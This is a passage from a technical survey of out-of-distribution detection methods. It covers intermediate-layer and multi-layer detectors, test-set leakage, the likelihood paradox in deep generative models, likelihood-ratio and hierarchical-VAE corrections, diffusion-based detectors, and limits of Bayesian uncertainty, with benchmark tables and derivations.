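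Later tests have been less favourable. Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, point out that a classifier learns partly by discarding irrelevant detail, and that preserving distances interferes with this. On CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation improved accuracy when they removed training images at random, but significantly reduced it when they made many classes unbalanced. They conclude that preserving distances helps only when the distances carry information about the labels.

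The methods may also fail to transfer to other kinds of data. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise imagined movements from electrical recordings of the brain, leaving out one movement each time as the OOD class. They compared seven detectors, including a radial basis head, Gaussian discriminant analysis and nearest neighbours. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout worked best, with AUROCs of up to 0.7. The recordings are so variable that, for many people, familiar movements produced more uncertainty than the unfamiliar one. Detection was better where the classifier worked well.

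Benkert and colleagues suggest letting the network compress its features and using the features from before it does. Their method attaches small classifiers to intermediate layers and combines their outputs into one uncertainty score, with weights fitted on held-out familiar data. It matched or beat other single-pass methods on standard benchmarks. They prove that some weighted combination of the layers' distances preserves the input distance, provided the first layer doesn't collapse. The proof doesn't guarantee that fitting on familiar data will find those weights.

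### Which layer to read

If later layers discard information, an earlier layer might detect unfamiliar inputs better. Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about this.

In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) computed the energy score at every layer, treating the activations as if they were logits. An oracle then picked the best hidden layer using the true OOD labels. The table gives AUROCs for the ordinary energy score and for the oracle's layer in five of the twelve combinations of network and training set. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

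| Network and training data | Near OOD, logits | Near OOD, best hidden layer | Far OOD, logits | Far OOD, best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.876 | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.960 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-200 | 0.825 | 0.867 | 0.909 | 0.761 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.759 | 0.790 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.794 | 0.939 | 0.961 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 0.629 | 0.741 | 0.787 | 0.884 |

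Over all twelve combinations, the oracle's layer beat the logits in ten of the far-OOD comparisons but only six of the near-OOD ones. It could lose because the oracle had to choose a hidden layer even when the logits were better. Later layers tended to be better for new classes, while early layers did well on corrupted images. For each of 19 types of corruption applied to CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and noise, at least one hidden layer beat the logits. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.83 for changes in brightness and from 0.84 to nearly 1 for Gaussian noise.

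*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) found that a single intermediate layer gave at best marginal and inconsistent gains over the last layer. The paper tested seven kinds of pretrained vision model on ImageNet, with plants and animals, scenes and textures as the OOD data.

The oracle accounts for much of the difference. It chose a layer separately for each OOD dataset, and also whether high or low energy should count as unfamiliar. Reversing the direction turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so no layer could score below 0.5. Meza De la Jara and colleagues, by contrast, always counted low confidence as unfamiliar. The oracle's results show that some layer separates a given pair of datasets, but nobody can make these choices for a shift they haven't yet seen.

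Meza De la Jara and colleagues read each layer through the model's final output map, as the logit lens does, so they could have missed signals that early layers store in different coordinates. Guglielmo and Masana avoided this problem by using the raw activations. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also didn't test image corruptions, the shift for which early layers helped most.

Architecture also matters, though the evidence is less clear. On ImageNet, the oracle gained only 0.003 to 0.031 with a ResNet-50, close to the "marginal" result, and about 0.1 with a Vision Transformer, though the baseline there was weak. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for an ImageNet Vision Transformer on eight OOD datasets. Energy averaged 0.708 and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.894. Much of what the oracle found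 in hidden layers may therefore have been available in the last layer's features, but not in the energy of its logits.

### Combining layers

No one knows the shift in advance, so an alternative to choosing one layer is to use several. Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances from different layers. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) criticizes this approach because fitting the weights requires OOD examples, which can bias the detector towards the kind of shift in those examples.

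The bias can be extreme. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) fitted the weights on one OOD dataset and tested on the same dataset or a different one. The networks, which included VGG16, an older convolutional network, had been trained on CIFAR-100. The OOD data were scenes (Places365) and house numbers (SVHN). The table gives AUROCs.

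| Detector | VGG16, scenes | VGG16, house numbers | Transformer, scenes | Transformer, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| All layers, weights fitted on the test's OOD dataset | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| All layers, weights fitted on the other OOD dataset | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Their method, no OOD data | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
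| Maximum softmax probability | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The AUROC of 0.03 means the transformer's detector ranked nearly every scene as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 images. The last layer alone, with no fitted weights, would have given 0.97. Extra layers helped VGG16 far more than they helped the transformer.

Capelli and colleagues detect unfamiliar inputs without using OOD data. They estimate from each layer which class the input seems to belong to, then compare these estimates with the typical ones for the predicted class. This improved on the maximum softmax probability by at most 0.04.

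Guglielmo and Masana got a similar result when they combined the energies of all layers instead of using the oracle. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best of three ways to combine them reached 0.851 on near-OOD and 0.890 on far-OOD data, both below the logits alone. A version that used Mahalanobis distances beat the logits on digits, house numbers and textures, but fell from 0.89 to 0.64 on scenes. Training every hidden layer to give high energy to a set of outlier images raised far-OOD AUROC from 0.849 to 0.985 but lowered classification accuracy by four points.

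Combining a few well-chosen layers seems to work better than using all of them. Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged the last layer's confidence with the confidence from a few other layers. They worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. To choose the layers without OOD data, they computed the averaged scores on familiar images for each candidate set and picked the set whose scores had the lowest entropy. This is only a heuristic, since a score that was the same for every image would have the lowest possible entropy but couldn't distinguish OOD images from familiar ones.

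With one version of CLIP on ImageNet, FPR@95 fell on average from 42.3% to 30.7%. It fell from 57.3% to 25.5% on textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% on one of the two scene datasets. On near-OOD data, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76. A larger CLIP model and ordinary supervised transformers gained almost nothing. Combinations of three to six layers worked best, but only four of the top 50 for ImageNet were also in the top 50 for Pascal-VOC. These results also use a looser definition of OOD than usual. It includes any class missing from the list of names, even though CLIP may well have seen many images of that class in training.

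The sparse-autoencoder detector that Karmacharya and colleagues published in July 2026 uses the same layers for every shift. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units out of many. The hope is that each unit stands for one recognisable concept. They trained one on each of several layers of a frozen classifier, using familiar images only, and stored the average code $\mu_{c,l}$ of each class $c$ at each layer $l$. For a new image with predicted class $\hat c$ and codes $z_l$, the familiarity score is the average cosine similarity

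$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

where $L$ is the set of layers. The table compares its AUROC with the best of seven other detectors on each dataset. Both networks had learned ImageNet.

| OOD data | Transformer, sparse codes | Transformer, best other | ResNet-50, sparse codes | ResNet-50, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
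| SSB-hard (near) | 0.726 | 0.726 | 0.643 | 0.725 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.784 | 0.819 |
| iNaturalist | 0.964 | 0.972 | 0.920 | 0.926 |
| Textures | 0.953 | 0.925 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| MNIST digits | 0.986 | 0.947 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Average of eight datasets | 0.924 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.893 |

The method has the highest average on both networks, but its advantage on the transformer comes mainly from images that look nothing like ImageNet. On the two near-OOD datasets, it ties with the best alternative on the transformer and does clearly worse on the ResNet-50.

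The most useful layer again depended on the data. The last layer was best for NINCO and for ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in paintings, sculptures and other renderings. Earlier layers were better for textures and for corrupted ImageNet photographs. This broadly matches the CIFAR results of Guglielmo and Masana. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which noise and blur change directly, while a new kind of animal has ordinary edges and differs only in their arrangement.

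Adding earlier layers improved the sparse-code detector on every dataset. It improved nearest-neighbour detection even more, with or without the autoencoders, although the sparse codes still gave better results overall. Detection with relative Mahalanobis distance sometimes got worse. The benefit of extra layers therefore depends on the detection score and does not require autoencoders.

Autoencoders can also partly explain why an input was flagged. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model, GPT-5.5, name the concept behind each unit from the images that activated it most, then judge whether the concepts active on a new image fitted that image. The concepts fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. The method requires training a separate autoencoder for each layer, but at test time it stores only one average code per class and layer,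 far less than nearest-neighbour methods store.

### A trained class in the OOD test set

A fault in the test data can change AUROC by more than any of these methods does. Balachandran audited a detector that measures how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. On a collection of scanned documents, its AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. The test labeled memos as unfamiliar, but the classifier had learned that class, and the training memos were also in the data used to fit the detector. The detector had correctly treated the memos as familiar, and the benchmark counted this as an error.

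Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training data, retrained the classifier and refitted the detectors.

| AUROC for memos | Class in the training data | Class removed |
|---|---|---|
| Audited detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Classifier trained with OOD labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The fault had also changed the ranking. Nearest neighbours came first on the faulty test, but Mahalanobis distance came first on the corrected one, slightly ahead of nearest neighbours.

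The last row suggests a way to find such leaks without retraining the network. The labelled classifier easily separates a class that the network has learned, but detectors fitted to data that include that class do badly. Balachandran flagged a test if the labelled classifier scored at least 0.95 and the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors scored below 0.65. This rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests. Among 24 standard pairings of image datasets, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data on a ResNet-50, a hard pair with no leak.

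Most of the image benchmarks above probably don't have this fault, because they take their OOD images from a different dataset. It is more likely in near-OOD tests made by setting aside a class from a single dataset. Image benchmarks do have other faults. In 2023, Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than half of the images in some popular OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. They built the NINCO dataset to avoid this.

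An AUROC well below 0.5 is a reason to check how the test was built before attributing the result to the detector. Such a score can also occur without a leak. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector scored 0.03 on scenes because its weights were badly fitted.

Leakage can also be only partly removed. In 20 of the clean tests, Balachandran removed the class from the data used to fit the detector but kept the network that had been trained on it. The better detector then scored between 0.81 and 1.00. Because the network had already learned to separate that class from the others, these scores probably overstate how well the detector would work on a class the network had never seen. A near-OOD result is much easier to interpret if the paper states whether the class was withheld from the network, the detector or both.

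## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with density models

A classifier's features may keep only what helps to tell its classes apart, but a density model has to account for the whole input. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density $p(x)$ to the training inputs and refusing to classify any new input whose density is below a threshold. A model fitted to images of cats and dogs should give an image of an aeroplane a low density. Hodge and colleagues note that this way of detecting unfamiliar inputs requires no labels.

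Deep generative models made the proposal practical for images. PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, predicts each pixel from the earlier ones and multiplies the probabilities. A normalising flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible network $f$ to turn the image into a vector that should follow a standard Gaussian, and computes

$$\ln p(x)=\ln p_z(f(x))+\ln\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

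where the last term accounts for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. Both give exact values, while a variational autoencoder gives a lower bound.

### The likelihood paradox

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick et al. (2018) trained Glow on one image dataset and measured the likelihood (the density the model gives to an input) of new images from that dataset and from another one. They reported it in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

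| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

The model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value makes the density of a typical house-number image about $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Nearly the whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few outliers.

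PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the result, and stopping training early would not have helped. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A Glow trained on SVHN, however, does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

### High density where samples never fall

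A region can have a very high density and still contain almost no samples. For example, a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has density proportional to $e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/2}$. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 1,000 from the origin, so the density at the origin is about $e^{500}$ times higher than at the sample. Yet nearly all samples lie in a shell between 29 and 34 units from the origin, called the Gaussian's typical set. This is because the volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows as $r^{999}$, so there is hardly any volume near the origin.

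Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that house numbers occupy a similar position in a model of CIFAR-10. This would explain why the model never generates anything like them despite their high likelihood. They therefore flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the test statistic is

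$$\hat\epsilon=\Big|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\ln p(x_m)-\hat H\Big|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\ln p(x)$ over the training set. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of size $M$ from held-out familiar images and take the value that 99% of those batches stay below.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 1% of familiar batches. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did equally well, so most of the benefit probably comes from checking for high values as well as low ones. Another test followed the Gaussian picture more closely by measuring how far $f(x)$ was from the typical shell. It flagged only 35% of SVHN batches, even with 25 images per batch. This is some evidence that typicality is not the full explanation, although Glow may not map its data to an exact Gaussian.

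The test fails when the model assigns similar likelihoods to both datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, gave CIFAR images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the portraits, so no test based on likelihood alone could separate them.

Using batches also assumes that the inputs in a batch are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) sets $M=1$ for recordings of brain activity, but a single likelihood is much noisier than an average. The same benchmark includes a density-of-states score, which combines several statistics from the model and measures how common their values are among familiar inputs.

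### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and has density $2x$. A value of 0.9 then has a density of 1.8 and a value of 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so the dark pixel looks more unusual. If we store $z=x^3$ instead, no information is lost, but the densities become 0.74 for the bright pixel and 6.7 for the dark one. The ranking has reversed because an invertible change of coordinates $f$ rescales the density:

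$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that whether an input is anomalous should not depend on the coordinates used to represent it. They prove that for almost any ranking of the inputs, some invertible change of coordinates makes the ranking by density match it. Typicality tests have the same problem, because some change of coordinates makes the data uniform, so that every point has the same density and passes the test.

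They also construct a case in ordinary pixel coordinates. Most pixels are one of many shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a person. But they are concentrated in a volume a thousandth the size of the black region, so a perfect density model gives white and black the same density and flags only the grey. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but equal densities require $1/1001$.)

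This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't explain why so many models using the same pixel coordinates assign higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to their training images. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues used still gave higher probability to SVHN, even though it assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, which an invertible relabelling leaves unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh accept that probabilities of discrete outcomes avoid the formal problem, but point out that someone has to choose how to divide the inputs into outcomes.

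### Smooth images are easy to predict

An image's log-likelihood is a sum of contributions from every pixel, and most pixels carry little information about what the image shows. In a smooth image, each pixel is close in value to its neighbours, so a model can predict it well whether the image shows a frog or a house number. SVHN images are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs.

The 2018 paper made a related argument using variance. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian and the OOD data have the same mean but a variance of 0.25. Their average log density is then higher than that of the model's own samples by $\tfrac12(1-0.25)=0.375$ per dimension, or 1,152 over 3,072 dimensions. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variance. For a simplified Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, a second-order approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever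 the network's weights. Nalisnick and colleagues then reduced the variance of both datasets by pulling pixel values towards grey, and the likelihoods rose as predicted.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of effect in an autoregressive model of clothing images, where likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black background pixels. The effect also occurred in a model of bacterial DNA, where likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C. That proportion varies widely between bacteria and does not necessarily indicate whether a species is new.

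### What a flow's architecture encourages

The training data do not determine a model's density away from the training images. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove that for any bounded density, there is another that matches it on every training image but gives chosen OOD images a value as high as we like. Both have the same training loss, so which one a model learns depends on its architecture and training procedure.

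Many flows use coupling layers. Each one leaves part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and transforms the rest:

$$y=\big(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\,e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

A small network computes $s$ and $t$. The likelihood rises with the sum of the $s$ values, but large values of $s$ also push $y$ away from the centre of the Gaussian unless $x_{\text{change}}+t$ is close to zero. Training therefore pushes $-t$ towards the values of the hidden pixels. With the usual checkerboard pattern, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, so the network can predict it in almost any smooth image.

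Hiding the whole top or bottom half did not prevent this. A flow trained on clothing could still fill in half of a handwritten digit, because an earlier layer had encoded that half in the visible part. Kirichenko and colleagues then added a narrow bottleneck to the small networks to limit how much they could copy. With this change, the flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits, although a flow trained on CelebA still gave SVHN a slightly higher likelihood than CelebA. This is good causal evidence that architecture matters, but it does not show that architecture explains everything, since PixelCNN has no coupling layers.

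Kirichenko and colleagues got a larger improvement by fitting flows to features from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet instead of to pixels. AUROC was close to 1 for flows trained on CelebA or SVHN features, and 0.73 for CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the OOD data. The classifier needs labelled training data, so this method loses part of the appeal of density models, which can be trained without labels.

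### Correcting for background and complexity

If low-level detail dominates the likelihood, one can subtract an estimate of its contribution. Ren and colleagues train a second, "background" model with the same architecture on corrupted copies of the training data, in which they have replaced some of the values at random, usually 10% to 20%. The corruption destroys shapes and motifs but keeps general statistics. The score is

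$$\text{LLR}(x)=\ln p_\theta(x)-\ln p_{\text{background}}(x)$$

and a low value suggests an OOD input. If the two models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The ratio also does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training data and OOD data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
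| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria and later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 |

An ensemble of 20 classifiers reached 0.695 on the bacterial DNA. The DNA result is probably the best guide to how the method would perform in practice, because its data are split by the year the bacteria were discovered, but it is also the weakest of the three results. The corruption rate needs tuning, and Ren and colleagues tuned it on other OOD data, such as greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs for the SVHN test. Le Lan and Dinh point out that choosing any background model means guessing what anomalies look like.

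Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use an image compressor, which needs no training, as the background model. If $L(x)$ is the size of the compressed image in bits, the score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

and a higher value suggests an OOD input. Suppose a model needs 3.5 bits per value for a photograph of a frog and 2.4 for a house number, while the compressor needs 6 and 4. The scores are −2.5 and −1.6, so the house number now looks more unfamiliar. A compressor that uses $L$ bits implicitly gives the image a probability of about $2^{-L}$, which makes this another likelihood ratio.

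Another fix is to train several generative models and penalise inputs whose likelihood varies across the models. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the method's published results, and Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.221 for it on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST.

### Comparing the layers of a hierarchical autoencoder

A hierarchical variational autoencoder may not need a separate background model, because its lower latent variables describe most of the low-level detail. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained one autoencoder on images of clothing and another on images of digits, then gave both the same images. The two models' features were strongly correlated in the early layers and less so in later ones, which suggests that the early features are generic.

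They also replaced the lower latent variables with samples from the model's prior, conditioned on the upper ones. Details then changed to whatever was most common in the training data. In portraits, sunglasses became ordinary glasses and then disappeared. An autoencoder trained on clothing reconstructed digits well from its lowest layer, but reconstructions from higher layers looked increasingly like clothing.

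The usual lower bound, $\mathcal L$, hardly uses this information. The lowest latent variables allow a good reconstruction of almost any image, and they also have the most dimensions, so they dominate the divergence terms. Havtorn and colleagues compare $\mathcal L$ with a second bound, which Lars Maaløe and colleagues had introduced in 2019:

$$\mathcal L^{>k}=\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}\mid x)}\right],\qquad z_{>k}\sim q(z_{>k}\mid x),\quad z_{\le k}\sim p(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})$$

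To compute it, encode the image, keep the latent variables above layer $k$, redraw the lowest $k$ from the prior, and see how well the result explains the image. The score is the difference

$$\text{LLR}^{>k}(x)=\mathcal L(x)-\mathcal L^{>k}(x)$$

Each bound equals $\ln p(x)$ minus a divergence from the exact posterior, so subtracting one bound from the other cancels $\ln p(x)$ and leaves only the difference between the divergences. A high score means that the upper layers, with typical details filled in, fit the image poorly. The table shows results for the model trained on Fashion-MNIST, in bits per dimension.

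| Images | All layers from the encoder | Lowest layer redrawn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.056 |
| MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.284 |

Redrawing the lowest layer of latent variables lowers the bound by five times as many bits for the digits as for the clothing. The ordinary bound gave an AUROC of 0.268, and the difference between the two bounds gave 0.964. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the best model, which had ten layers of latent variables, reached 0.891. Earlier corrections work less well with autoencoders on this pair. Havtorn and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.265 for the background ratio, and they measured 0.833 for the complexity correction with one of their own models.

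The choice of $k$ matters a great deal. In the ten-layer model, redrawing one layer lowered the bound by 5.3 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 images and 4.3 for SVHN images, which is the wrong order because the drop should be larger for the unfamiliar SVHN images. Redrawing two layers lowered it by 16.2 and 22.8. Havtorn and colleagues reported the $k$ with the highest AUROC on each OOD dataset, much as the oracle of Guglielmo and Masana chose the best hidden layer. Havtorn's group calls the method fully unsupervised and suggests that practitioners use whichever $k$ gives the score furthest from its usual range on familiar images. The reported AUROCs do not show how well that rule works. The group also expects the score to fail when only low-level statistics have changed.

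Posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the prior for some latent variables, weakens the comparison. If the upper layers have collapsed, $\mathcal L^{>k}$ measures how well random samples from the model match the image, and they match poorly whether or not the image is familiar. If the redrawn layers have collapsed, redrawing them changes nothing and every image scores zero. To keep the layers in use, Havtorn and colleagues added skip connections between them and exempted a small amount of divergence from the training penalty. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) addresses how many latent dimensions each layer should have for OOD detection.

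### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and also gives a bound on an image's likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects this bound too, mainly through the terms for low noise. Most diffusion-based detectors instead add noise to an image, let the model remove it and measure the reconstruction error. They assume that the model restores familiar images better.

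That assumption can fail even for a perfect denoiser. Suppose the familiar data consist of the values −1 and 1, the OOD value is 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. It is rarely possible to determine which familiar value a noisy input came from, so the best prediction is near 0. The denoiser's average squared error is therefore 0.80 for familiar inputs and only 0.17 for the OOD one. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the error is almost 0 for familiar inputs and 0.77 for the OOD one, so the OOD input has the larger error, as assumed.

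Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove a general version of this. The gap in reconstruction error is the sum of two terms. One measures how far the two distributions differ and is never negative, while the other reflects which inputs are easier to denoise and can be negative. They also show that in cases like the example, the denoiser's remaining uncertainty is higher for OOD inputs at every noise level. In the example, this uncertainty, measured as average variance at the higher noise level, is 0.83 for the OOD value and 0.80 for the familiar ones, which is the right order but a weak signal.

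This uncertainty is related to how strongly the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. *EigenScore* (2025) estimates the uncertainty from the denoiser's output. DUO measures the response of an intermediate layer and adds the reconstruction error. It uses only familiar images to choose the layer, noise levels and weights. Other detectors, such as DiffPath, summarise how an image changes along the noising process instead of reconstructing it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes this approach for medical scans.

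Javid and colleagues compared 13 detectors on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA), using each in turn as the training data and the other three as OOD data. The table gives the average AUROC over all 12 pairs and the results for three individual pairs, with the training data named first.

| Detector | Average | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
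| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.484 |
| With complexity correction | 0.576 | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.466 |
| Typicality test | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.464 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.496 |
| DiffPath | 0.784 | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.887 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 |

The best detectors in late 2026 therefore still use generative models but no longer rely on the likelihood. The complexity correction changed AUROC by at most 0.02 on any pair, although the 2023 paper had used its own corrected ratio and reported results close to the best of its time. No detector is reliable on every pair. DUO, trained on photographs of everyday objects in CIFAR-100, hardly distinguishes them from celebrity portraits. DiffPath does well on that pair, but its AUROC falls to 0.328 when the training data are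 house numbers and the OOD data are portraits. DUO's AUROC of 0.876 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is about what an ordinary classifier's confidence achieved on near-OOD images in the November 2026 benchmark, though the tests are not directly comparable. DUO needs 197 passes through the network per image, compared with 7,000 for EigenScore and one for the classifier.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit builds a distribution from weighted sums and products of simple ones, arranged so that it can compute exact marginal and conditional probabilities efficiently. *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) used circuits as classifiers and found that, despite their exact calculations, they were overconfident on OOD images, as neural networks often are. The paper proposed a form of Monte Carlo dropout that uses a formula instead of repeated sampling. This method raised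 precision, averaged over all detection thresholds, by a factor of 2.2 on two OOD datasets and 2.7 on another.

According to *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), OOD detection with probabilistic circuits has received little attention. The paper's method uses the likelihood at every node of the circuit, not just the overall likelihood at the root, so it can distinguish inputs with the same overall likelihood. Comparing layers helps in a similar way in a hierarchical autoencoder. Like the original typicality test, though, the method works on batches, so it can detect that a stream of photographs has changed but cannot flag an individual photograph as unfamiliar.

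## Whether a model's uncertainty can show that an input is unfamiliar

Factorised posteriors can be overconfident between clusters of data, ensemble members can share mistakes, and density models can give images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs they were trained on. More accurate inference may not fix these failures. D'Angelo and Henning argue that even an exact Bayesian posterior need not be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual scores do not measure unfamiliarity, however accurately they are computed.

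### When data settle the question everywhere

Epistemic uncertainty works as a detector only if the functions that remain plausible after training agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, give a counterexample with only two possible functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input.

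Suppose that $f$ is either $g(x)=x$ or $h(x)=x+1$, with equal prior probability, and that $g$ generates the data, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. Each observation raises the log odds in favour of $g$ by 2 on average, so after ten observations the odds are typically around half a billion to one. If $p$ is the posterior probability of $g$, the variance of $f(x)$ is $p(1-p)$ at every $x$. It is practically zero both at $x=0.5$, in the middle of the data, and at $x=1{,}000$, far outside their range. The uncertainty does not distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, even though the model is correct and the inference is exact.

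A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but this helps identify unfamiliar inputs only if the functions that fit the training data give different outputs on inputs unlike that data. Whether they do depends on the prior over functions, which comes from the architecture and the prior over the weights.

### Exact inference with different kernels

D'Angelo and Henning examine this using Gaussian process regression, which has an exact posterior. The variance at a new input $x_*$ is

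$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)]=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_i\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is how much the training inputs $x_i$ reduce it. With the distance-based kernel with length scale $\ell$ from the first section, called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere and the sum approaches zero far from the data. The posterior variance then behaves roughly like a constant minus an estimate of the density $p(x)$, which is what a detector needs.

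With other kernels, the posterior variance can be higher at an observed input than at unobserved ones. For example, the kernel $k(x,x')=xx'$ describes straight lines through the origin, and its posterior variance increases with distance from the origin. After a single observation at $x=5$ with a noise variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.96 at $x=5$, 0.04 at $x=1$ and 0 at the origin.

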